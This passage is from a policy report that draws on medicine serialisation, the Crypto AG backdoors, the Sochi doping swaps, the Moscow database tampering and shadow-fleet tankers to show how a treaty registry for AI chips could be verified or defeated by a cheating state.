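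In 2014 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced SHIELD, a more ambitious programme to develop a chiplet about a tenth of a millimetre across that would cost less than a cent. Manufacturers would put one inside the package of each chip. The chiplet would hold a secret key, have sensors to record signs of tampering, and be fragile enough to break if somebody tried to move it.

To check a chip, an inspector would hold a probe close to the package. The probe would power the chiplet, read its serial number and pass on a challenge from a central server. The chiplet would encrypt its answer with its key, and the server would check the answer. Unlike DNA ink, the chiplet would give every chip a separate identity, so two chips reporting the same identity would show that something was wrong.

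DARPA has since ended the programme, and the chiplet does not appear to have come into routine use. The Defense Logistics Agency was still using plant DNA when it asked for alternatives in 2026.

Even a chiplet that worked perfectly would have proved only its own identity, so an inspector would still have to trust that the packaging plant had put it next to the right die.

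## Package-level tracking of medicines, 2011 to 2026

The code on a box of prescription medicine identifies that individual box, unlike the plant DNA on military microchips, which identified whoever had marked the chip and could be shared by thousands of chips. Any pharmacy with a scanner can read the code. The European Union passed a law requiring such codes in 2011, and the United States followed in 2013. The European system checks the code when the box reaches the patient, while the American one relies on each owner to pass records to the next, and criminals have tried to get around both.

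### The code on the pack

World Pharma Today lists four elements in the European code: a product number, a batch number, an expiry date and a random serial number. The product number is the same on every box of a given medicine, and the batch number is the same on every box from one production run, which helps with recalls. American packs have the same four elements.

Random serial numbers make forgery harder because a forger has to copy a number from a real pack. If the numbers ran in order, a forger who had seen pack 1,000 could safely guess that pack 1,001 existed.

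The code is on the packaging, so it cannot show whether someone has changed the pills inside. European packs must therefore also have an anti-tampering device, such as a seal that visibly breaks. The European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024) says that the rules never specified what this device should look like, which can make it less effective.

### One box in Europe

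The European law is the Falsified Medicines Directive. Its detailed rules took effect on 9 February 2019. Greece and Italy already had their own systems and joined only in 2025 and 2026.

Suppose a factory in Denmark packs a box of tablets bound for a pharmacy in Lyon. Before releasing the box, the manufacturer uploads its serial number to a European hub, which passes it to the French national database, where it is listed as active. A French wholesaler buys the box directly from the manufacturer, so it doesn't have to scan it. Wholesalers must scan boxes from riskier sources, such as another wholesaler that the manufacturer has not designated. When a patient brings a prescription, the pharmacist scans the box, the database confirms that the number is active, and the pharmacist's system cancels the number. Anyone who scans the same number later will get an alert.

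The pharmacist also gets an alert if nobody ever registered the number. An undeclared box therefore can't pass through a pharmacy that scans properly.

The system records very little between the factory and the pharmacy. The Commission notes that it does not show where packs are or how many are in stock, because it was not designed to. Some manufacturers would like to turn it into a full track-and-trace system. With a chip registry that copied the European design unchanged, inspectors could confirm that a number was genuine and unused, but could not tell which country the chip was in.

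### One bottle in the United States

The American law, the Drug Supply Chain Security Act, was signed on 27 November 2013. It requires whoever sells a pack to give the buyer a record that identifies the pack, names the buyer and seller, and affirms that the pack came from an authorised company. There is no central database of these records, which companies used to send as PDF files and now increasingly exchange in a standard electronic format.

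Gilead Sciences' *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2026), from a lawsuit over resold HIV medicines, traces one bottle of Biktarvy, a daily pill. Gilead, the manufacturer, sold it to McKesson, an authorised distributor, which sold it to a pharmacy in Philadelphia. The pharmacy dispensed it to a patient in October 2025. The tracking record ended there because the law covers only sales between companies. The pharmacy did not have to cancel the bottle's serial number.

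In December a pharmacist helping Gilead bought the same bottle through an online marketplace where pharmacies sell to one another. The seller, a pharmacy in Queens, New York, charged about 53% less than the manufacturer's list price. The bottle was dirty, its patient leaflet was missing, and bits of ink had come off where somebody had apparently peeled away the patient's label. Gilead looked up the serial number in its own records, then asked first McKesson and then the Philadelphia pharmacy where the bottle had gone. If Gilead's allegations are right, a patient had sold the bottle and it had re-entered the trade as new.

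The trace worked much like a gun trace. It went through one company at a time and could start only once someone had the item. If the Philadelphia pharmacy had cancelled the number in a shared database, any later buyer could have discovered the cancellation with one scan.

### Fourteen years to comply

The Act gave the industry ten years to prepare for electronic tracing of individual packs, which became compulsory on 27 November 2023. Many companies were not ready. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed a one-year "stabilization period", which FDA's *Drug Supply Chain Security Act Exemptions* (2024) describes as time to troubleshoot systems and let them mature. The FDA then gave companies with faulty data more time after November 2024.

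The FDA gave small pharmacies even longer, exempting them in June 2024 until 27 November 2026. On 6 August 2026 it extended the exemption to 27 November 2027, according to ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief*. The exemption covers a pharmacy if the company that owns it has no more than 25 full-time pharmacists and qualified technicians. According to the FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*, the agency wants to use the time to finish a study of what small pharmacies can manage, publish it for comment and hold a public meeting. More than 500 small dispensers answered its survey.

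The exemption is partial. *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026), from NCPA, the independent pharmacies' association, reminds members that they must still buy from authorised companies, investigate suspect products and keep access to transaction data. Manufacturers, wholesalers and larger pharmacies that can't meet the full requirements must now ask the FDA for individual waivers.

The whole drug supply chain will comply in late 2027 at the earliest, 14 years after the Act, even though all its companies work under one government. A chip treaty would start with far fewer manufacturers, which should make the first step quicker. But the many small businesses at the end of the drug chain were the slowest to comply, and AI chips also pass through scattered resellers.

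### Ten billion packs a year

Queirós reports in *EMVO and EMVS Update* that the European system handles about 14 billion transactions a year from more than 145,000 connected users in 31 countries. EMVO (2025), the non-profit organisation that runs the central hub, counts ten billion packs a year, roughly 500 times the estimated number of frontier AI chips in the world.

False alarms have been a much bigger problem than size. In 2019, the first year, about 3% of scans produced a false alert. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that EMVO wanted to cut that rate at least a hundredfold before pharmacies had to hold back every pack that caused an alert. Countries therefore let pharmacists dispense such packs after checking the packaging carefully. They extended this arrangement several times, and six countries still allowed it in March 2024. During those years, a pharmacist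 could overrule a correct alert because the box looked genuine, and good forgers work hardest on the box's appearance.

The alert rate has fallen a great deal. TraceLink, a software company, gives 0.18% for February 2022, although EMVO had changed how it calculated the rate the year before. By December 2025 it was 0.08%, still above EMVO's target of 0.05%. Finland's rate was lower, at about one alert per 10,000 scans (0.01%) in 2025, according to FiMVO (2026), which runs the Finnish system. The main causes of alerts are manufacturers uploading wrong data, scanners misreading codes, and pharmacists scanning the same box twice.

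Even an alert rate of 0.08% produces between 8 and 11 million alerts a year, depending on whether one multiplies by packs or by transactions. The European Medicines Agency had recorded only 11 confirmed falsifications between 2019 and mid-2024 among the medicines it tracks. National authorities will have found others, but nearly every alert must still be false. If inspectors scanned all 20 million AI chips once a year with the same error rate, they would get about 16,000 alerts, and a treaty would need a quick, routine procedure for resolving them.

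False alarms also discourage scanning. Some pharmacists told the Commission's consultants that they skipped the scan because alerts held up the queue and annoyed patients. In September 2023 pharmacies and hospitals were failing to cancel the numbers on 26% of the packs they dispensed. By December 2025 the figure was about 10%, which is still roughly a billion packs a year. The database continues to list the numbers on those packs as unused, and a forger who finds an empty box can copy its number.

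Hospitals complain that scanning packs one by one takes too long, and an expert group proposed a combined code that would cancel many at once. Data-centre operators would probably ask for one code per rack for the same reason, but scanning that code would not reveal whether somebody had removed a board.

Manufacturers pay for the databases, while pharmacies mainly contribute staff time. If each scan takes five seconds, scanning ten billion packs a year takes about 14 million hours. The benefit to Europe is hard to judge. The Commission found the national data too inconsistent to show whether falsification had risen or fallen, and every national authority that answered its survey thought its supply chain had been safe before the system was introduced. The best evidence that the system works comes from individual cases.

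### Fake Ozempic with genuine numbers

In 2023 demand for Ozempic, a diabetes drug that many people take to lose weight, exceeded supply. On 18 October the European Medicines Agency announced that wholesalers in the EU and Britain had received fake pens with German labels (EMA 2023). The packs had batch numbers, barcodes and serial numbers from genuine Ozempic. But when somebody scanned the packs, the database showed the serial numbers as inactive, presumably because a pharmacy had already dispensed the originals.

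These packs were exposed because the number was already recorded as used. A check limited to whether the number existed would have passed them.

The scan came late, however. *Ozempic-Fälschung*, an article in the German pharmacy assistants' magazine PTA in Love, reports that 199 packs went from an Austrian wholesaler to a company in south-west Germany that prosecutors were investigating. According to The Independent, some of the pens then went from Germany to two British wholesalers. The Austrian and German regulators cited wholesalers for failing to follow required procedures, including security measures, so an earlier scan would probably have stopped the pens sooner. The British regulator, MHRA (2023), said it had accounted for all the affected pens in Britain and that none had reached patients there. None turned up in ordinary European pharmacies either.

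EDQM's *OMCL confirms falsification of Ozempic® batches* reports that a laboratory found a fast-acting insulin in suspect pens instead of Ozempic's active ingredient, a substitution that could have killed someone. Austria's regulator reported that fake Ozempic had harmed people, but a pharmacy scan doesn't protect someone who buys a drug outside the legal trade.

The forgers also made the investigators' work easier. PTA in Love's *Ozempic 1 mg* lists only two serial numbers for the fakes that the German regulator had identified, each from a genuine batch. A more careful forger would copy many numbers from boxes still on the shelf and sell the fakes quickly. A pharmacist might then scan a fake before the genuine box with the same number. The fake would pass, and the alert would come only when the genuine box was scanned. Two scans of one number prove that something is wrong, but they don't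 show which box is fake. Similarly, if two AI chips reported the same serial number, inspectors would have to examine both.

Fake Ozempic reached the American supply chain that December, and detecting it depended on a person noticing. ASRN's *Why Counterfeit Ozempic Is A Global-Growth Industry* recounts how a drug wholesaler's quality director looked at photographs of boxes his boss was considering buying and saw that they all had the same serial number. The needles also looked slightly wrong, and the label on each pen was a little crooked. The wholesaler called the manufacturer, and three days later the FDA warned the whole country. In a system like Europe's, a pharmacy could have dispensed at most one of those boxes before the shared number set off an alert.

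### HIV medicines with forged histories

A larger American fraud depended on the papers. Patrick and Charles Boyd owned Safe Chain Solutions, a licensed wholesaler in Maryland. Between April 2020 and September 2021 they bought more than 28,000 bottles of HIV medicine on the black market for $92.8 million and sold them to pharmacies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced*. One supplier testified that he bought bottles from patients on the street, peeled off the labels and posted the bottles in cardboard boxes, some of which he had found in the rubbish.

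The Boyds paid over $3,000 a bottle on average, so a low price can't explain why buyers failed to check, as it might with AOG's engine parts. Pharmacies had the legally required records, which looked complete.

Gilead Sciences' *Second Amended Complaint* (2021) describes how the forgeries worked. Gilead sold HIV medicines to only 16 American distributors and published their names, yet many of the forged histories began with a sale from Gilead to somebody else. A pharmacist could have spotted these quickly by checking the list. Better forgeries began with a distributor on the list, and only Gilead or that distributor could expose them, because their own records showed that the sale had never happened.

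In one case Gilead obtained two histories of the same bottle. The one Safe Chain gave the pharmacy in January 2021 started with a sale to an unauthorised company. The one it gave Gilead the next month added an earlier step, through an authorised distributor in Puerto Rico, and filled in a missing date and reference number. Metadata in the second PDF showed that Safe Chain had created it on 19 February, three days before sending it. Partnership for Safe Medicines (2026), a group that campaigns against counterfeit drugs, describes a trial exhibit in which Charles Boyd corrects the work of a consultant hired to provide transaction records for medicines that Safe Chain had already sold.

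Neither these records nor the serial numbers on the bottles stopped the fraud. Pharmacies and patients complained that bottles were dirty or held the wrong pills. One man took an antipsychotic, thinking it was his HIV medicine, and lost consciousness for 24 hours. The Boyds ignored repeated warnings from Safe Chain's own director of compliance and kept buying for months after the first complaints. A jury convicted both brothers in October 2025, and in March 2026 a judge sentenced them to 18 and 20 years in prison.

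Gilead's lawsuit alleged that a network of companies and individuals had sold 85,247 bottles worth more than $250 million, according to the Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Fake HIV medication has made its way to U.S. pharmacies—and patients* (2022).

Gilead and its real distributors had the information to expose the forged histories from the start. BioSpace's *Gilead Alleges $250 Million of Counterfeit HIV Drugs Were Sold* reports that one distributor, named in the papers for some suspect bottles, used its transaction data to confirm that the bottles had never passed through its facilities, but only after the fact.

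The Boyds' fraud ended before the electronic requirements took effect. The requirements should make this kind of forgery harder, since a computer can query a manufacturer far more easily than a pharmacist can telephone one. They do less to stop sellers who provide no history at all. When Gilead's helper tried to get the records for the medicines from Queens, the calls went to voicemail. The marketplaces typically hide the seller's name until the goods arrive, and Gilead complains that manufacturers and regulators cannot see the sales.

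### Medicines sold twice in China

China uses pack codes mainly to protect public insurance money. A patient can buy an insured medicine for part of its price and sell it to a dealer. The dealer sells it to another pharmacy, which may bill the insurance fund for it again. This is diversion rather than counterfeiting, since the pills can be genuine and the box unopened.

Each pack of medicine in China has a unique 20-digit code (Yicai Global, *China to Achieve Full Traceability of Drugs, Medical Consumables By Year End*). By January 2025, nearly 95% of the hospitals and pharmacies in the insurance scheme were using the codes (Wang, *Drug traceability code implementations reaches nearly 95%*, 2025). Since 1 July 2025, hospitals and pharmacies in the scheme have had to scan the code before the insurance fund will settle a claim (Cisema, *China Mandates Full Drug Traceability for Insurance Reimbursement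 Starting July 2025*, 2025).

Detection is then simple. Suppose a pharmacy scans a box in March and claims for it, and a pharmacy in another city claims for the same code in May. The insurance agency's computer finds two claims for one box and sends the case to investigators. Nobody has to follow the box between the cities or know that the dealer exists.

In April 2026 the National Healthcare Security Administration, which oversees the insurance funds, began a national campaign against resold medicines, using lists of such duplicate claims as a starting point. The campaign runs in two phases, April to July and September to November, according to GMT8 Press (2026). The agency calls the duplicates suspicious leads, which is apt because scanning mistakes also create them. A clerk might scan one box three times instead of scanning three boxes, for example, and Europe's experience suggests that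 there will be many such mistakes.

The method can miss a resale if the second buyer pays cash, because nobody files a second insurance claim and the agency may never see the code again. It does catch people who defraud the fund twice with the same box, whom the agency most wants to catch.

### Who gains from a scan

A duplicated serial number is detected only if both holders scan it and someone compares the scans. In China, a pharmacy that doesn't scan doesn't get paid, and the agency that compares the codes is protecting its own money. Most European pharmacists are legally required to scan, but scanning slows them down and brings them little benefit, which probably helps explain why they skipped a quarter of the packs in 2023. Four of the 19 countries in the Commission's survey used the system for reimbursement, and others could copy them. The American law, which some AI treaty papers cite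 as a precedent, gives a small pharmacy even less reason to scan, because the pharmacy has to buy equipment and train staff mostly to protect patients from frauds it will rarely see.

A pharmacist handles a box of medicine just before somebody uses it up, so one scan is enough and the number can be cancelled for good. AI chips have no equivalent checkpoint, because a chip starts work when it reaches the data centre and may run there for years. A treaty would therefore need repeated scans, and owners would need a reason to allow them. An honest owner might agree in exchange for repairs, software updates or proof that a second-hand chip isn't stolen, but someone who has smuggled in 10,000 chips has a great deal to lose from a scan and nothing to gain.

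A government could copy the serial numbers of its declared chips onto undeclared ones in a hidden data centre. If that data centre never reported to the registry, each number would appear in the registry only once, and inspectors would have no duplicates to find.

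## When a state controls the maker, the registry or the inspectors

Gilead and its distributors could expose the forged drug histories because they had accurate records of their own and good reason to produce them. A government that wants to cheat can try to control the people who keep such records. It may own the company that makes the item, find a registry that will cooperate or employ the inspectors.

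### A maker that two spy agencies owned

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned it and rigged the machines so that they could easily break the customers' codes. The customers came from more than 120 countries and included Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican, according to a Washington Post investigation that the Daily Herald reprinted. The company had made a deal with the CIA in 1951, Gizmodo reports. The two agencies became its owners on 12 June 1970, with half the shares each. The CIA owned it alone from 30 June 1994, according to Crypto Museum.

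A buyer could still check quite a lot. The machine did come from Crypto AG, so its serial number and delivery papers would have been in order. It also worked, in that one machine turned a message into apparent gibberish and another with the same key turned it back. A buyer who opened two machines of the same model would probably have found that they matched.

None of this shows how hard a code is to break. An eavesdropper facing a sound cipher can do little except try an impossibly large number of keys. A weakened cipher's output can look just as random, but anyone who knows the weakness can decrypt it much faster. A buyer could have found the weakness only with the full design and mathematicians about as good as those who had hidden it. A government with such mathematicians had less need to buy from a Swiss company.

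Questioning the staff would not have helped much, because most of them apparently had no idea who owned the company.

Kornbluh (2020), of the National Security Archive, writes that the spying lasted more than half a century. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, points out that people had long known the company was putting backdoors in its equipment for the Americans. The news in 2020 was that journalists had obtained classified documents, including the CIA's history of the operation. So the company kept selling machines to governments for years after the suspicion became public.

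A chip treaty could put many governments in the position of Crypto AG's customers. If inspectors rely on a message that each chip signs with a key its maker installed, a country that imports its chips has to trust the maker and any government that could pressure it. China might reasonably fear that American chips in its data centres were being used to spy on it, or that American chips elsewhere could send the registry false data. An intelligence service can also steal a maker's keys without owning the company.

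### Numbered bottles at Sochi

Drug testing in sport has most of the parts of a tracking scheme. An athlete's urine goes into two numbered bottles, A and B, and the athlete's name is on a form that the laboratory is not supposed to see. The laboratory tests the A bottle and keeps the B bottle sealed in case the athlete disputes the result. The caps are tamper-evident, so opening a bottle should leave visible damage. Berlinger, the manufacturer, stated that neither it nor an independent Swiss institute had ever managed to open a sealed bottle in tests, including the model used at Sochi (the statement appears on a wiki, Citizens Commission).

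In May 2016 Grigory Rodchenkov, the former director of Moscow's anti-doping laboratory, told the New York Times that he had helped swap Russian athletes' samples at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets the rules and accredits laboratories, appointed Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate. McLaren found in his first report (in WADA, *The Independent Person Reports*, 2018) that Russia's Ministry of Sport had directed the scheme with help from the FSB, the country's security service.

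*The Independent Person 2nd Report* (McLaren, 2016) describes how the samples were swapped. The ministry listed protected athletes, who supplied clean urine before the Games. The FSB kept this urine in freezers in a building next to the laboratory. During the Games, the athletes photographed their forms and sent the pictures to an official, so the laboratory learned which bottle numbers were theirs. At night, after the last foreign staff had left, the head of sample reception passed the bottles through a hole in the wall to Rodchenkov and an FSB officer with a cover job as a maintenance engineer, who had the clean urine ready.

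The seals had worked until the FSB set out to defeat them. In September 2012 WADA asked for 67 stored samples, and Rodchenkov could tamper with only the A samples of ten athletes because he couldn't open the B bottles. By February 2013 the FSB had removed its first caps. After Sochi its team visited the Moscow laboratory about once a month, and the laboratory swapped 5 to 20 samples each time.

WADA also tried a surprise inspection. On 9 December 2014 it ordered the Moscow laboratory to keep all its samples, without mentioning a visit. But its inspectors needed visas, and on 11 December the ministry told Rodchenkov that they were coming. The FSB team opened bottles the next day so that the laboratory could replace the worst samples, and Rodchenkov had 1,417 older samples destroyed before the inspectors arrived on 17 December.

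American missile inspectors named the base they would inspect only after landing in Russia. WADA's team had only one possible destination, and the ministry had about six days to prepare. A chip treaty would need to give inspectors long-term visas before anyone knew which site they would visit.

### Scratches, salt and DNA

None of McLaren's witnesses had seen anyone take a cap off. He hired an expert in tool marks, who showed that a cap could be removed and put back without leaving damage an untrained eye would notice. Scratches on the inside of the cap were visible under a microscope, however.

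The expert found similar scratches on bottles from protected athletes at Sochi. McLaren's summary gives the number of Olympic bottles examined as 44, but a later chapter gives 96. Of 21 bottles from the Paralympics, 18 had the scratches, and leaked sediment hid the inside of the other three caps.

The most convincing result comes from the samples that WADA took from Moscow. Rodchenkov had listed 37 that he knew contained banned drugs. The expert examined 26 of these and found scratches on all but one. Rodchenkov had said that nobody had swapped that one, which the expert did not know at the time. Scratches from ordinary handling would be unlikely to match his account so closely.

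Salt levels in the urine provided more evidence. The laboratory had added salt or water to the clean urine so that its density would match the figure on the athlete's form. A London laboratory measured the salt in the protected athletes' Sochi samples, and a kidney specialist judged that eight could not have come from a healthy person, because six had too much salt and two had too little. All eight B bottles also had scratches. McLaren had 96 salt results, so this test exposed only about one sample in twelve.

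DNA tests did not expose the athletes who had supplied urine in advance, because their bottles held their own urine. But the swappers often had to improvise, and the tests found signs of some of those swaps. The women's ice hockey players joined the protected list late, and Rodchenkov worried that the freezers held little or none of their urine. Samples from two of them contained male DNA. Among the samples that the laboratory had probably swapped just before WADA's visit, eight had DNA that did not match the athlete or the athlete's other samples.

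McLaren concluded that more than 1,000 athletes had taken part in the wider cover-up or benefited from it. He left it to the sports federations to decide whether the evidence proved a case against any individual.

The samples had been in storage for more than two years before investigators learned from Rodchenkov's account to check the caps for scratches and the urine for excess salt. Chip inspectors would be wise to keep old seals, tags and a few retired chips outside the country they came from, because somebody may later explain what is wrong with them.

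### The Moscow database

For most athletes the laboratory used a simpler method. When a first test suggested a banned drug, a ministry official decided whether to save the athlete. If the official chose to, the laboratory reported a negative result to WADA. But its internal database still held many of the original findings.

For years the Russian authorities refused to hand over this database, saying it was evidence in a criminal investigation. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency* (2020) describes how WADA obtained copies. In October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a copy covering January 2012 to August 2015. In September 2018 WADA lifted its suspension of Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, on condition that WADA received an authentic copy by the end of the year. The deadline passed, and in January 2019 a WADA team copied more than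 23 terabytes of data in Moscow.

WADA's investigators compared the leaked copy of the Moscow laboratory's data with the official one. Sports Integrity Initiative's *Moscow LIMS manipulation* (2019) summarises their findings. In the leaked copy, 245 samples had suspicious first results that did not appear in the official one. Somebody had deleted about 20,000 files between 1 and 9 January 2019, just before WADA's team arrived. The laboratory's systems administrator had also set the clock back to November 2015, which made new changes look old. When he corrected it on 8 January, he entered the month before the day, so the system briefly ran on a date in August 2019.

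The forgers also added evidence. In the official copy of the laboratory's internal forum, they replaced a message that had read "ok" with an incriminating note about samples and a bonus. This note and other planted messages supported the Russian authorities' claim that Rodchenkov had invented positive tests to extort money from athletes.

They seem to have used McLaren's published evidence as a guide to what to delete. In one series of samples from 2012, all 38 suspicious results that he had mentioned were missing from the official copy, while the 17 he had not mentioned were still there. When investigators publish all their evidence, a cheat can work out what they have not found. A chip inspectorate might do better to ask for the complete records before it publishes its evidence.

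WADA had found suspicious data on 298 athletes, and the deletions and alterations weakened the possible cases against 145 of them, according to a passage from its report quoted by the Russian state news agency TASS.

RUSADA denied that anyone had deliberately manipulated the data. In December 2020 the arbitrators ruled against it, finding "deliberate, sophisticated and brazen alterations". They noted that the laboratory was then supposedly a crime scene, controlled by investigators who answer to Russia's president. WADA (2021), which won the case, quotes these findings in a legal note but complains that the penalties last only two years instead of the four it wanted. RUSADA (2021) still rejected the findings but chose not to appeal. The Investigative Committee of Russia, which had sealed the laboratory, blames Rodchenkov and unidentified others for changing the database.

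RUSADA had also argued that it should not have to answer for people it did not control. The arbitrators replied that the system would be "toothless" if a national agency could escape penalties by blaming its own government. A chip treaty could sensibly adopt the same rule and hold each country responsible for any falsification of its registry, whoever carried it out.

WADA did eventually get a lot out of the data. By April 2026, sports bodies had imposed 302 sanctions on 291 Russian athletes, according to The Star's *Doping-Russian doping investigation hits milestone with over 300 sanctions, says WADA* (2026). In athletics alone, prosecutors won 66 cases, and athletes lost medals from as far back as 2005. Athletics Integrity Unit's *Howman* (2026) says the prosecutors announced the last of those decisions in November 2025, more than eleven years after Sochi.

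### Ships with dead ships' numbers

A large merchant ship has an identity number from a scheme run by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. It keeps this IMO number for life, even if its name or owner changes. Its flag shows the country that registered it and whose rules it must obey. Owners of tankers that carry Russian, Iranian or Venezuelan oil in breach of sanctions have good reason to disguise both the number and the flag.

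Some owners give their tanker the number of one that has been scrapped. Lloyd's List's *Tanker identity theft cases have risen dramatically this year* (2025) identified 46 such numbers in active use, up from 19 a year earlier. Lloyd's List's *From zombie tankers to fake IMO numbers* reports that others use the identity of a working ship or invent a number that is not in any official register. In January 2026, a tanker under American sanctions sailed through the English Channel while broadcasting the number of a ship that no longer existed or had left the register, according to RUSI's *Russian 'zombie' tanker sanctioned by US sails through English Channel* (2026).

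Still, 46 is only about 3% of the 1,423 tankers that VesselTracker (2025) counted in sanctioned trade that December. Changing flags is much more common. VesselTracker found that 80% of the vessels sanctioned in 2025 had changed flags, and that the average delay before the change had fallen from 267 days in 2018 to 64 days.

The new flag may be false, meaning the country has no record of the ship. Windward, a maritime data company, found that 40% of the tankers in the Iranian part of this fleet and 30% in the Russian part used fraudulent registries, signalled false flags or had no known flag. Splash247's *Grey fleet grows faster than enforcement can keep up* reports these figures and adds that the number of falsely flagged ships had doubled in less than a year.

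A permissive registry is a different problem, because the registration is real but officials ask few questions. RUSI's *From Sanctions to the Scrapyard* describes shadow fleets that rely on countries with weak checks and little ability to enforce their rules. Freight News' *Shadow tanker fleet expands* reports that the European Union has sanctioned two ship registries.

Even the size of the fleet is uncertain. S&P Global counted 978 tankers in September 2025, 561 of which carried Russian oil. In May 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence listed 854 in the Russian fleet alone (Euromaidan Press' *More than half shadow fleet's oil tankers are corroding toward disaster* (2026)). PISM, a Polish research institute, says Russia has built up at least 700 vessels dedicated to the purpose. These organizations use different definitions and have different interests, so comparing their totals is not a reliable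 way to tell whether the fleet grew between those dates.

Ships are a weaker example of state control than Crypto AG or Sochi. A country whose flag is falsely claimed is usually a victim of the fraud, and Russia does not need to control a foreign registry if tanker owners can find one that makes few checks. Any treaty that lets each country keep its own list of chips could have the same problem. Owners could register their chips in whichever country checked least, even if that country did nothing worse than neglect its duties.

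A single numbering authority helps people detect fraud, but it doesn't ensure that anyone can act on it. Journalists could identify the 46 numbers because a shared list showed that those ships had gone for scrap, much as Europe's medicines database showed that the fake Ozempic's numbers were no longer active. A pharmacist can refuse to hand over a suspect box. At sea, the country whose flag a ship flies is supposed to discipline it, but a ship flying a false flag may have no country responsible for it.

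### Why the safeguards fail together

Most tracking schemes are designed to stop fraudsters who have no official help. Someone who forges an engine part's certificate, for example, has to deceive the buyer, the manufacturer, the regulator and the police, each of whom may notice something different.

Suppose four independent checks each catch 80% of frauds. The chance of a fraud getting past all four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If a government controls three of them, only the fourth can still catch its frauds, and the chance rises to 20%, 125 times as high. Adding a fifth and a sixth check makes no difference if the same government controls those too.

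In one operation at Sochi, the ministry and the FSB got around four safeguards that had looked separate: the anonymous bottle numbers, the sealed caps, the restricted storeroom and the laboratory's own staff. Later, WADA's visa applications gave advance warning of its surprise inspection, and somebody altered the laboratory's database while the police agency that should have preserved it had custody of the laboratory. The AOG forger had no state protecting him. A British court ordered his company to hand over its sales records, and the Serious Fraud Office arrested him. It is hard to imagine either happening if the company had been a front for the British government.

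Who employs the people who run each safeguard therefore matters more than the number of safeguards. A weak check under foreign control may well be worth more than several strong ones that the cheating government controls.

### How outsiders found out

The governments in these cases did get caught, which is a reason to doubt this pessimistic argument. A copy of the Moscow records had left the country, and the Sochi bottles were stored where foreign experts could later examine them. Insiders also talked, or their documents leaked. A government cannot easily recover evidence that is already abroad, even if it can give orders to everyone on its territory.

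Discovery took anywhere from months to decades. The Crypto AG documents were published half a century after the company's purchase, and the Sochi swaps became public after 27 months. WADA opened a formal case over the altered database in September 2019, eight months after copying it, because it already had an earlier version to compare. This is a strong argument for requiring every country to send copies of its chip registry abroad at regular intervals, so that nobody can rewrite it undetected.

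A foreign copy is useful only if the original entries were true. WADA had always had its own database of results, but the Moscow laboratory entered false ones. For one athlete, the laboratory reported a testosterone ratio of 1.3, which is normal, while its internal records gave 6.7, which is strong evidence of doping. The leaked copy was valuable because it came from the system the laboratory used for its own work. People who run a large fraud usually need accurate records somewhere, for example to track which athlete's clean urine is in which freezer. Treaty inspectors should therefore ask for copies of the records that factories and data centres need for their own work, as well as the reports that governments prepare for inspectors.

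Relying on insiders is riskier. McLaren found that some witnesses refused to talk because they feared retaliation, and Rodchenkov has had to change his appearance for his safety. Secrets are also easier to keep when fewer people know them. The doping scheme involved officials, laboratory staff, coaches and hundreds of athletes, and it lasted about four years. At Crypto AG, most employees did not know the secret, and it lasted for decades. Hiding 10,000 chips in an army warehouse might take only a few dozen people who already had security clearances, so it would be more like Crypto AG.

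The evidence is also biased, because this list can include only the schemes that came to light, and nobody knows how many others are still secret.

Late discovery is less useful for AI than for sport. A federation can take back a gold medal after ten years and give it to the runner-up. A government that secretly trained a forbidden AI system would have been able to use it until it was discovered, and two years is a long time in AI. The prospect of exposure might deter some governments, but it did not deter the people who altered the Moscow data in December 2018 and January 2019. They did so more than two years after McLaren's first report, when the Russian authorities already knew that WADA had a leaked copy.

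## Factory serial numbers and returns records for chips

Companies that make AI chips keep detailed records of individual chips, mostly to find out why some fail and whether the warranty covers them. Treaty inspectors would want these records because the people who wrote them needed them to be accurate. WADA wanted the Moscow laboratory's internal database for much the same reason.

### From the wafer to the rack

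A foundry makes dies on thin discs of silicon called wafers, which it processes in batches called lots. A wafer holds dozens of large dies, so a lot number, a wafer number and a pair of coordinates together identify each one. During testing, the factory typically writes these into permanent memory on the die, along with the version of the test program, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure* explains. Software can read this electronic chip ID only while the die has power. A forger who could program another die could copy the ID, which is partly why designers now also build in secret keys.

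The packaging company adds its own records. Amkor's *Adding Value with Unit Level Traceability ULT in Automotive Packaging* (2020) lists what the company can record for each package: the die's wafer and its position on that wafer, the strip of material the package sat on, and the equipment that handled it at each step. Amkor can also print a small square barcode on the package that links to this information, and a camera can read the barcode even if the chip no longer works. Many packages also carry a lot code and a date code, but these are the same for every chip in a batch.

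Nvidia puts a sticker with a serial number on each circuit board, and software can read the same number. Several GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip Nvidia sells) on one board may share a board serial number, according to the manual for nvidia-smi, Nvidia's GPU monitoring program. Each GPU therefore also has its own identifier, called a UUID, which isn't printed on any label. The manual describes both numbers as unchangeable but doesn't specify whether they are stored in the die or in a memory chip on the board. A memory chip would be much easier to replace.

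The server's builder assigns it a separate serial number. Technicians can often read the GPUs' serial numbers through the server's management controller, a small separate computer that works without the main operating system. But some servers have no such controller, and some controllers cannot list GPU serial numbers (NVIDIA, 2023). In NVIDIA's sample output, the field for the server's own serial number is blank.

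Usually no single company needs the whole chain of records. The foundry knows where on the wafer a die came from, the packaging company knows which package it went into, Nvidia and its contractors know which board the package is on, and the server builder knows which server it shipped the board in. The data-centre owner knows where the server is now. To trace a chip from the rack back to the wafer, an inspector would need all of these companies to have kept their records and to be willing to share them.

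The factory records could also help inspectors find undeclared chips. Suppose a wafer has 60 dies, 45 pass the test, and the packaging company can account for 43. The other two should be in a stockroom or a scrap bin, and an inspector can ask to see them. A government that controlled the foundry could still have it record good dies as failures.

### The SEMI standards

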